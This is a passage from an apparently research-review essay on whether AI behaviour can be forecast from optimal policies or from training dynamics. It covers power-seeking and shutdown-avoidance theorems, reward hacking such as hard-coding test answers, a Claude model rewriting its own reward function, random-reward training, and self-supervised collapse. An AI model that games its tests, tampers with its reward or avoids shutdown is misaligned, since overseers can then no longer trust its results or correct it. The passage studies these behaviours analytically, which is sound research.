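Two later papers tried to reach similar conclusions about agents that are not optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with *retargetability*. A decision procedure takes some setting, such as a reward function, and produces an outcome. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes $A$ to another set $B$ if rearranging the setting can turn every case that leads to $A$ into one that leads to $B$. If $n$ different rearrangements do this, and they never produce the same setting twice, then among all the rearrangements of any setting

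$$\#(\text{settings leading to } B) \;\geq\; n \times \#(\text{settings leading to } A).$$

A perfect maximizer satisfies the condition when $B$ has more outcomes than $A$, but so do much cruder procedures. One of the paper's examples reads a number from 1 to 6 and makes Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. Another tries actions, sometimes at random, learns how much reward they give and then repeats the one that seems best. A procedure that always picks the same action fails the condition.

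Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses deadly rooms to collect treasure and rewards are rare. Suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one that explores three more rooms can also get a sword. If the key earns a larger reward than the sword, a capable agent may stay. Swapping the two rewards would make it leave.

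Turner and Tadepalli argue that DQN, a 2015 reinforcement learning method, can't be retargeted in this way because it never learns to leave the first room under any such reward. Go-Explore, a later method built to explore widely, probably can be. They speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable. In 2022 they thought agents were harmless mainly because they couldn't yet learn the long action sequences involved, a reason that would no longer apply once agents could learn them.

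This generalization doesn't require optimality, but a forecaster still needs to study training. DQN and Go-Explore can be trained on the same game with the same reward, so the optimal policy is the same for both. But the retargetability condition depends on which outcomes training can discover, and those differ between the two algorithms.

An agent might not pursue the reward it was trained on, even if the training method is retargetable. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore focuses on a goal that the agent learns instead of the training reward. It defines the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training would be optimal. The paper's example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin always sits at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "get to the end"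 are both compatible with the agent's behavior. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent that learned the second goal runs past it.

Suppose the agent is now in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Training doesn't constrain rewards in states that the agent never visited, so a goal stays compatible with training when those rewards are swapped. The swapping argument therefore applies again. If there are $n$ suitable states that the agent could keep returning to, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for $n = 9$.

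Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions:

- the agent learns a goal during training;
- the goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set;
- the environment has finitely many states and actions;
- rewards are never negative;
- the agent gives future rewards nearly as much weight as present ones;
- no state from training is reachable from the new situation.

The argument still relies on optimality, but for a different objective. The agent behaves optimally for its learned goal, both in training and in the new situation.

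Krakovna and Kramar make shutdown look especially unattractive by having the off state give its reward only once, instead of at every step forever as in the first theorem. In the robot example, suppose the off state gives 5 once, the dock gives 2 per step, the hallway behind the door gives nothing, and each later step counts for 0.9 of the one before. The dock is then worth 18 and the off state 5. All six assignments now favor the door, compared with four of six before. The share of reward functions that favor staying on therefore depends partly on how the modeler scores being off, and a real machine's training doesn't settle how to score it.

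### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, challenged this approach in an online discussion with Turner, who had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Ngo answered that it depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably acquire such goals if developers trained it on a random reward, but a randomly initialized network would probably get stuck in a local optimum early on and never form a concept of goals. Developers control the rewards until an agent becomes highly intelligent, so they might produce one that still lacks whatever large-scale ambition requires.

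Turner agreed that the path of training matters. Ngo went further and called thinking about optimal policies at all "misguided". He argued, for example, that the arrangement of neurons that maximized a person's reproductive fitness would probably include enormous knowledge at birth, and that this fact is useless for predicting or changing what people do.

Turner disagreed, and gave the clearest statement of the burden-of-proof claim. He wrote that researchers often train with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, so they should understand how that policy behaves. He argued that anyone whose proposal is unsafe at the optimum but safe on realistic training paths "should have a strong story for why". He admitted in a footnote that the proofs he had in mind cover tabular algorithms, which store a separate entry for each state and are not used for serious applications.

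Ngo replied that almost none of this theory holds for neural networks, and that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power. He also denied that understanding the optimum has to come first. He said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft but could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would not take over the world.

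Turner saw optimal policies as a simple model, like a physicist's spherical cow, to which one adds the real-world differences that matter. Ngo thought they modeled a different phenomenon, since an optimal tabular policy is more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Turner then gave an argument that doesn't assume optimality. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. Similarly, he argued, if people can see that most goals are better served by staying switched on, a more intelligent system can too.

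This is a better argument than the appeal to convergence proofs, because it requires only a competent agent with goals. Ngo's last objection was that whether an agent seeks power depends on the goals it learned, which may look very different from reward functions. He wrote that gradient descent might easily produce agents that follow rules and rarely produce agents that plan toward outcomes, in which case agents trained on almost any reward could perform well without ever seeking power. Turner accepted that this was an important consideration.

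Later he added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that he himself had been very wrong to disagree. He wrote that not listening had been a serious error that made his work have much less impact. He still thought the theorems were interesting as statements about systems that plan with internal goals, but not as statements about optimal policies for a reward function. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that thinking of reinforcement learning as reward maximization had led him to misdirect thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems.

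The retraction is about studying optimal policies, and the demand for a "strong story" can hold without them. Ngo's own example, AlphaStar, meets that demand because its safety has an obvious explanation. It was built to play StarCraft, and nothing in that training teaches it to act in the wider world.

### Thorstad's objections

Even a correct theorem about optimal agents might not support the conclusions people draw from it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue power, and that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for catastrophe need the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about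 other people, fairness and the law. The theorems mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which fall well short of disempowering humanity.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although the question is what will happen given their choices. He finds it odd to treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity while modeling them with simple forms of reinforcement learning and without moral understanding.

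In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) restates much of this and raises two objections to the counting itself. In one, the designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either this is an easy fix for the danger, or an intelligent agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do. The objection is strong because the number of states depends on how the modeler divides up the world.

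The other objection is to arguments that swap values between actions. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives values that are just as easy to write down, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have ended up with them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more bad arrangements without making them more likely. The same objection applies to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that a goal is drawn at random from the training-compatible goals. They call this a simplifying assumption and ask for research on whether it holds.

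Thorstad's evidence that advanced systems would have better values is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model that gives the answers its raters approve of would respond the same way, so the exchange can't count against Cotra or Christiano.

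### The three claims after BYOL

BYOL is a counterexample to the general claim that a trained system will be at or near its optimum. Anyone who uses Bostrom's passage or the optimal-policy theorem to predict what a trained system will do therefore needs a reason to expect that system to get close to its optimum. There may be such a reason for a program that searches for high-reward moves as it plays.

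The claim that updates move a system toward better-scoring behavior is true only for some update rules. It holds on average for plain policy gradient, but not for stop-gradient updates such as BYOL's, which can raise the loss. BYOL is therefore not a counterexample to Cotra or Christiano when developers train with plain policy gradient.

Turner replied to Christiano that his description fits plain policy gradient but not DQN. DQN learns to predict the future reward of each action, and its training target includes a prediction from an older copy of its network. The update treats this target as fixed, much as BYOL does with its target vector. Forecasters therefore need to check which parts of a training system follow the slope of the reward. DQN's failure to leave the first room shows that they also need to check whether the better-scoring behavior turns up during training.

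The claim about the burden of proof holds up best. BYOL and SimSiam worked before anyone could fully explain why, so the lack of an explanation doesn't show that a method is unsafe. But without one, people can't say where the method will stop working, as SimSiam did with smaller encoders.

Collapse is also easy to detect from the spread of the outputs. Deceiving a rater is much harder to detect, because the deception corrupts the rating, which is itself the measurement. Turner's demand therefore has more force for human feedback than for image encoders.

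Methods that look safe at the optimum also carry the burden of proof, because a useless model can reach the same loss as the wanted one. Under SimSiam's loss, for example, a constant encoder does as well as an ideal one.

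## The case for predicting from the training process

An argument from training starts with the update rule. For policy gradient, the rule is short enough to work through by hand.

### One policy-gradient step

Write $\pi_\theta(a)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$. The model samples an action, receives a reward $r$, and changes its weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a).$$

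The gradient points in the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. The reward's only role in the rule is to multiply this gradient, so a large reward gives a large step, a reward of zero gives none, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

Suppose a model that writes programs has two ways to handle a hard task. It can write a real function, which passes half the tests and earns 0.5, or it can hard-code the expected answers, which passes every test and earns 1. A single weight sets the choice, and the probability of writing the real function is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 2.2$ this is 90%, which leaves 10% for hard-coding. With a learning rate of 1, the next step depends on what the model happens to do:

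| Sampled action | Reward | Gradient of log-probability | Change in $\theta$ | Chance of hard-coding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real function | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.05 | 9.6% |
| hard-coded answers | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 21.5% |

The optimal policy is to hard-code every time, yet nine steps in ten move the model away from it. The remaining step is large enough to outweigh the other nine. The average change is $0.9 \times 0.05 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = -0.045$, which equals the slope of the expected reward, $1 - 0.5p$.

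The average step therefore moves the model toward the optimum, but its speed depends on the starting point. If every step were the average one, a model that initially hard-codes 10% of the time would reach 50% after about 27 steps. Starting from one in a thousand would take about 2,000 steps, and from one in a million about 2 million, even though the reward and the optimal policy are the same in all three cases. Real training uses samples, so a model that starts at one in a million and trains on 100,000 samples has about a 90% chance of never hard-coding, in which case every update favors the real function.

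Most methods subtract a *baseline* from the reward, such as the average reward so far. At the start of the example the average is 0.55, so writing the real function counts as −0.05, and sampling it makes it less likely. Because the probabilities have to add up to one, hard-coding becomes slightly more likely even though the model didn't sample it. But the baseline exceeds 0.5 only if the model has already sampled some hard-coded programs. If it has only written real functions, the baseline is 0.5 and the updates are zero.

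A neural network uses the same weights to compute action probabilities in many different situations, so an update to the probability of one action also changes the probabilities of similar actions. Policy gradient can therefore strengthen behavior that never occurred in training. A forecaster has to know what the network treats as similar, and the reward function doesn't contain that information.

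### Updates that follow no objective

The average step follows the slope of the expected reward only if the programmer uses the exact formula, and much software doesn't. The difference appears when an episode has many steps and the designers discount later rewards by $\gamma$ per step. The slope of the expected discounted reward is then

$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\; Q_\gamma(S_t, A_t)\Big],$$

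where $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, and $Q_\gamma$ is the discounted reward that the model can expect from that point on. Most implementations leave out the factor $\gamma^t$ in front and keep the discount inside $Q_\gamma$. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the result need not be the gradient of any function.

Their proof uses a game with two rooms. In the first room the player can go on or quit. In the second, one of the two actions earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Each room has its own weight, and $\sigma(\theta_i)$ is the probability of the better action in room $i$. The usual update moves the two weights by

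$$F_1 = \gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2).$$

The exact formula would put a $\gamma$ in both. This update fails the same test as the stop-gradient update of the two-number model, because the rate at which $F_1$ changes with $\theta_2$ and the rate at which $F_2$ changes with $\theta_1$ differ by $(1-\gamma)\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which is positive for every discount $\gamma$ below 1.

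In another of their examples, a single weight sets the chance of choosing the first action in every state, and $\gamma = 0$, so only the immediate reward counts. Always choosing the first action earns +1, then −2, then +100. Always choosing the second earns −1, then +2, then −100. The exact formula ignores everything after the opening move, so it favors the first action. Without the outer factor, the update also counts the second move, where the first action is worse by 4, which outweighs its advantage of 2 on the opening move. Training therefore takes the chance of the first action to zero, which gives the worst possible return with or without discounting.

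Nota and Thomas also found that all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, leave out the factor. Only one of the eight original papers pointed this out. Most of these algorithms add other changes that the theorem doesn't cover. They work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas call the reason an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted reward. If that is right, the example above is an extreme case of an error that is usually tolerable.

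The problem disappears when $\gamma = 1$ or when an episode has only one step, as when a language model writes one answer and gets one reward for it. For an agent that takes hundreds of actions under a discount, the claim that training climbs the reward needs checking before anyone bases a forecast on it.

### Reward as a reinforcer

Turner drew a broader conclusion from the update rule in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defined a reward optimizer as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and argued that policy gradient would probably not produce one. He suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the signal changes the network.

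Turner's main example is a robot that is rewarded with a button press whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash and cans, so the updates strengthen the computations that lead to trash in cans. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes the updates. Turner saw no reason for it to press the button itself, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing, and nothing in its training has made that a goal. He originally claimed in the essay that reward strengthens whatever computation came just before it. He later corrected this to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

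The essay also points out that the theorems guaranteeing convergence to an optimal policy assume that the agent keeps trying every action. Turner wrote that if these theorems applied to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force everyone to travel there and take it. Real agents don't try everything, because an agent that did would soon destroy itself.

Turner answered the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always comes with reward. If the agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects for reaching goals and for reaching red things just as strongly as for seeking reward. He also pointed to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly want other things.

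This answer works where reward and task always coincide, but Christiano's selection argument concerns the cases where they differ. In the discussion under the essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, suggested that an agent might come to want the task early on, while reward and task still agree, and later avoid situations that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden replied that this seems plausible if reward and task rarely differ but differ by a lot when they do, as when an AI could seize control of its own reward. It seemed less plausible to him if they differ slightly almost everywhere, as with human ratings, where a model can nearly always get a slightly higher rating by working out what the rater will like.

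The two-action example supports Finnveden's distinction. A model may never sample the action of seizing control of the reward, so the high reward for doing so may never affect training. But a language model flatters raters from the start, so every batch contains examples of flattery for the update to strengthen.

Another objection was that the essay's basic point was not new. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and four colleagues, had already distinguished the objective that training scores from the objective that a trained system pursues, as one of the five pointed out in a comment on the essay. Turner replied that the paper still calls the reward an "objective", when it is really a schedule of updates. The co-author considered this a matter of terminology, since the paper's account of deceptive models makes sense only if training merely reinforces what a model already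 does. Turner granted that the disagreement might be partly about framing but mostly kept his view, adding that he kept seeing people call the point obvious and then reason as if it were false.

A more damaging objection is that a policy can learn to plan for reward internally. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds sometimes swap. Policy gradient can train a network with no memory to pull the better lever, but after a swap the network will keep pulling the same one until many more updates have undone the habit. A *recurrent* network, which carries information from one pull to the next, can do better if its input includes its past rewards. Training can teach it to switch levers after a run of failures, and it can then do so with its weights frozen.

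The best time to switch follows from probability theory. If the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 99, each failure multiplies them by four, because a failure is four times as likely on the bad lever. The odds are 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four, so the best policy switches after the fourth. Training pushes the network toward this policy even though the update rule contains no model of levers or swaps. The trained network then chooses actions by their expected reward.

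The objection refutes the inference from "the update only reinforces" to "the trained system doesn't pursue reward". Turner limited his claim to model-free policy gradient, in which the training algorithm doesn't plan ahead, but the inference fails even there, because the network itself can learn to plan. Whether it does depends on what the network can remember, whether its input reveals past rewards, and how much the training tasks vary.

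### Gaming the specification

By 2025, language models were gaming their tests often enough that people asked Turner whether his 2022 essay had been wrong. He answered in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. The term "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. In specification gaming, a model scores well by an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers to tests. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function to always return the highest possible number. Turner argued that nearly everything developers had seen was specification gaming, and that his essay was only about reward optimization.

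Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded progressively worse forms of gaming, then gave it a task in which it could rewrite its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. This fits his earlier prediction that trained systems would show little tendency to tamper with their reward.

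A low tampering rate describes the model at the time of the test and is weaker evidence about what it will do after further training. A policy gradient update could strengthen the behavior in those eight trials if tampering earned more reward. With the settings of the two-action example, an action that starts at this rate would reach 50% after about 8,300 average steps. The rate also doesn't show why the model tampered. Turner makes the same point about motives in general, since a model that reasons about "getting high reward" could be using the phrase loosely, repeating what it read about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

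Turner conceded a flaw in one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that a reward-seeking goal would have to form early in reinforcement learning, when a system knows nothing about reward. But a language model has already read a lot about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur in the first batch, and the update can strengthen them. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, partly for this reason. He adds that models may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs seek reward and may come to act it out, and that developers could probably get a model to prioritize reward by telling it to.

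He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he wrote down two conditions under which he would be wrong. The first is a credible published result in which a system trained by standard reinforcement learning

- chooses more reward without task completion over task completion without more reward, in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks;
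- does so without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so;
- tries to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or by deceiving whatever assigns it.

The second requires such a result plus evidence that the behavior didn't come from training on text about AI. That evidence could be a replication on a model trained without any, or a credible analysis showing that reinforcement learning alone produced the behavior.

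These conditions are more demanding than the 2022 definition. A model that hard-codes test answers gets reward without completing the task, so a habit of doing this nearly meets the original definition. Only the requirement to influence the signal itself clearly excludes it. The distinction is also hard to apply in practice. A reply under the 2025 essay described a model that had to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return zero. Another commenter considered the timer an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of it, but agreed that there are probably edge cases.

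Others doubted that the distinction matters much for safety. One commenter wrote that models like OpenAI's o3 "want" to "solve the task", where solving the task means something closer to the reward than to what people intended. If this tendency grows, the commenter argued, it could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as pure reward optimization would. Another replied that the distinction does matter for strategy, because with a true reward optimizer, developers would worry less about whether it had learned some other goal and more about protecting the reward channel. Both sides treat the trained model's behavior as a question for experiment, which is most of what Turner asked for in 2022.

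### Training on random rewards

Random rewards separate the two kinds of forecast neatly. If a coin toss decides the reward for each answer, every policy has the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal. The plain policy gradient is zero on average too. The reward is independent of the answer, and probabilities always sum to one, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)] = \mathbb{E}[r]\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = 0.$$

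In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards, which did not depend on whether its answers were correct. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

*Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by one of the co-authors, gives earlier figures for more kinds of reward. Random rewards gained 15.8 points, correct rewards gained 24.6, and rewarding only wrong answers gained 21.2. The last result contradicts a prediction from the global optimum most sharply, because the policy that maximizes that reward gets every problem wrong.

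Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the training method. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and scores each one against the group's average. GRPO can take several steps on the same samples, so it *clips* the update to prevent large changes. Once the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) has risen by 20% after a good score, or fallen by 20% after a bad one, that token stops contributing to the update. For a token that starts at 10%, the limits are 8% and 12%, and both apply. For a token that starts at 85%, the lower limit is 68%, but the upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push this token up and down equally often, but only the downward pushes can be clipped, so clipping favors what the model already does most.

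In Qwen's case this was a habit of working through problems in Python-like code without running it. Under these uninformative rewards, the share of answers that used such code rose from 65% to over 90%, and Qwen's answers are more often correct when they use it. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, other families of open models, gained little or nothing. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* supports part of this account. It finds that standard clipping makes a model's output less varied even when the rewards are purely random.

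Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and doesn't explain the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to data contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems before. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse, as one would predict from the optimum. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the baselines, comparing the scores in papers like this one with official and standardized evaluations. They argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

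Contamination is not the whole explanation either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. They compared two saved versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of the main stage of its original training, with an accuracy of 2.5%, and one from slightly later, with 13.5%. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. On answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On answers written by the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.

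This also means that having fewer wrong answers rewarded by chance can't fully explain why accurate models do better. The two models received the same rewards for the same answers, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the math questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%.

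The best runs overstate the typical gain. One of the 16 runs of the later model reached 80%, but the mean gain in that group was only 4.5 points. Picking the best run also requires measuring accuracy, which brings back the information that the random reward left out. The average gains are still above zero, so some effect remains. *Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

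The optimum was no use for forecasting this result, and a forecast from the plain policy gradient formula alone would also have been wrong. A correct forecast would have required knowing details of GRPO, the particular model's tendencies, and possibly what was in its training data. Researchers learned the result by running the experiment, and more than a year later they still disagree about the reason for it.

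### Can anyone forecast training?

Explanations that come after the result are easy to produce and often wrong. BYOL is an early example. In August 2020, about two months after BYOL's release, Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht reported in a blog post that their version did no better than a random network once they removed *batch normalization*, a common layer that rescales each number using its average and spread across the batch of images. They argued that the layer lets each image's output depend on the other images in the batch, so the network in effect compares images with one another. BYOL would then be a contrastive method, with the term that pushes outputs apart implicit in the architecture.

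If the explanation were right, any normalization that treats each image separately would lead to collapse. Richemond, Grill and colleagues tested this in *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (October 2020) by replacing batch normalization with group normalization and weight standardization, neither of which mixes information between images. BYOL reached 73.9% in the linear test, compared with 74.3% for the original. With no normalization but carefully chosen starting weights, it still reached 65.7%. SimSiam also avoided collapse without batch normalization in its projector and predictor, though it scored poorly.

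Fetterman and Albrecht correctly observed that removing the layer and changing nothing else ruins training. But the layer mattered because it kept the network trainable, which other techniques can also do. A forecaster who relied on their explanation would have expected BYOL to fail in the group-normalization run, but it worked.

Tian and colleagues did better in 2021 by using a theory to design a new method. In their linear model, as in the two-number model, the predictor and the encoder grow to match each other. The predictor ends up with the same principal directions as the encoder's outputs, and its strength in each direction is proportional to the square root of the outputs' mean square in that direction. If that is all the predictor learns, a formula can replace its training, and their method, DirectPred, uses such a formula.

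1. Keep a running average of the correlation matrix of the encoder's outputs, which records how strongly each pair of output numbers varies together.
2. Find the matrix's eigenvectors, the independent directions in which the outputs vary, and its eigenvalues $s_j$, the mean square of the outputs along each direction.
3. Build a linear predictor that multiplies direction $j$ by
$$p_j = \sqrt{s_j} + \epsilon \max_k s_k,$$
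where $\epsilon$ is a small constant.

In the two-number model, the outputs' mean square is proportional to $a^2$, so its square root is proportional to $a$, which $b$ approaches during training. The extra term raises the multiplier in weak directions. Without it, a direction could start in the basin of collapse, as an encoder does when its predictor weight is below 0.054, and shrink to zero.

Tian and colleagues then tested DirectPred on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a network far from linear. These are the linear-test scores:

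| Predictor | 60 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| two layers, trained | 64.7% | 72.5% |
| one linear layer, trained | 59.4% | 69.9% |
| one linear layer, set by DirectPred | 64.4% | 72.4% |

The formula beat a trained predictor of the same shape by 5 points after 60 epochs and by 2.5 points after 300, and it nearly matched BYOL's standard two-layer predictor. This is much better evidence than an explanation of known results would be, because the theory came first and a wrong account of the predictor could easily have led to collapse or useless vectors.

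The theory predicted that the method would work, but not how well, and it did not predict the partial collapse that Li and colleagues found in smaller encoders a year later.

The collapse theory was possible because the behavior it predicts depends on two matrices and a few constants. No comparable theory seems to exist for the rate at which a language model will try to rewrite its reward function, so forecasters have to measure that rate on the model itself. If the rate is 8 in 33,000, they would need about 12,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

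## The case for objectives whose optimum is the wanted result

BYOL and SimSiam work only while training avoids collapse, and Li and colleagues showed that a smaller encoder can be enough to cause it. To avoid depending on the training path, some researchers change the objective so that its best solution is one they would accept. Longer training or a better optimizer should then not make the model useless. In self-supervised learning, this means adding a penalty for collapse. In AI alignment, the best-known attempt is a game in which honest play is supposed to win.

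### A penalty for constant outputs

*VICReg* (2021) keeps the agreement term, which is the mean squared distance between the vectors of two views, and adds two penalties. Suppose a batch has $N$ images and the encoder gives each one a vector of $D$ numbers. Write $Z$ for the table of these vectors, $z^j$ for its $j$-th column and $C(Z)$ for the covariance matrix of the columns. The penalties are

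$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j}\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\Big), \qquad c(Z) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i\neq j}\big[C(Z)\big]_{i,j}^2.$$

The variance term $v$ is positive when an output number has a standard deviation below about 1 across the batch. The constant $\epsilon = 0.0001$ keeps the square root smooth. The covariance term $c$ is positive when two output numbers rise and fall together. The loss adds both penalties for both views, with weights the designers choose.

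Take four images and two output numbers. Suppose all weights are 1 and both views of each image already get the same vector, so the agreement term is zero.

| Encoder | Vectors of the four images | Variance terms | Covariance terms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | (0, 0) for every image | 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 |
| redundant | (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| spread out | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

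If the loss measured only agreement, all three encoders would score 0. The constant encoder has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0001} = 0.01$ in each column, so the variance term adds 0.99 to the loss per view. The redundant encoder has partially collapsed, because its second number repeats the first. The covariance between the two numbers is 4/3, which adds 1.78 per view. At equal weights the redundant encoder scores worse than the constant one, but a variance weight above about 1.8 reverses that order. Label-free methods for language models add a second term to a consistency reward for a similar reason.

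A variance penalty also repairs the two-number model. Drop the predictor and the stop-gradient, and keep the weight decay at 0.1. The mean of $(x-y)^2$ is $3 + 3 - 4 = 2$, so for positive $a$ the loss is

$$L(a) = 1.05\,a^2 + \max\big(0,\ 1-\sqrt{3}\,a\big).$$

The collapsed encoder now has a loss of 1, and the minimum loss is 0.35, at $a = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$. Plain gradient descent reaches this minimum from any positive start, including 0.04, from which the stop-gradient update collapsed. The forecaster no longer needs to know the starting point, but still needs to know the weights. If the variance penalty has a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the minimum moves to $a \approx 0.08$, a much smaller encoder.

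### The hidden constraint in BYOL

BYOL and SimSiam may impose something like the covariance term without stating it. Liu, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles*, analyzed a version of BYOL with a linear encoder and a linear predictor $W$. Write $F$ for the encoder's outputs on a batch, scaled so that $FF^\top$ is the average product of each pair of output numbers. They proved that training with weight decay $\eta$ gives

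$$W^\top W = FF^\top + e^{-2\eta t}\,C,$$

where $C$ depends only on the starting weights. The last term fades, so the predictor comes to match the encoder's outputs, as in the two-number model.

This relation alone doesn't make the output numbers uncorrelated. Liu and colleagues also relied on their observation that $W$ approached a multiple of the identity matrix when they trained BYOL with a linear predictor on ImageNet, which would make $FF^\top$ a multiple of the identity too. Most of the predictor's eigenvalues approached a common value, although some went to zero. The outputs' correlation matrix also moved closer to the identity during training in BYOL and SimSiam, as it did in VICReg.

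They then removed the stop-gradient and penalized the gap between $W^\top W$ and $FF^\top$ directly. This collapsed, since an encoder and predictor that are both zero satisfy the relation perfectly. The method worked once they standardized the outputs, rescaling each output number to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the batch. It scored 61.4% in the linear test after 100 epochs, compared with 50.9% for standardization without the penalty. A tuned version reached 67.3%, close to SimSiam's 68.1% and above VICReg's 65.1% with the same projector.

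The penalty also worked without standardization when the predictor was fixed at the identity, reaching 62.6%. In that form it requires uncorrelated outputs of a fixed size, which is nearly what VICReg requires. The experiments therefore support a link between the two families of methods, but the constraint that BYOL's updates enforce does not exclude collapse when used as an objective unless something else sets the scale of the outputs.

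### LeJEPA

VICReg's penalties depend only on variances and covariances, which can be the same for very different distributions. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) instead specifies the whole distribution of the encoder's outputs. Its target is an *isotropic Gaussian*, a bell-shaped cloud of vectors with the same spread in every direction.

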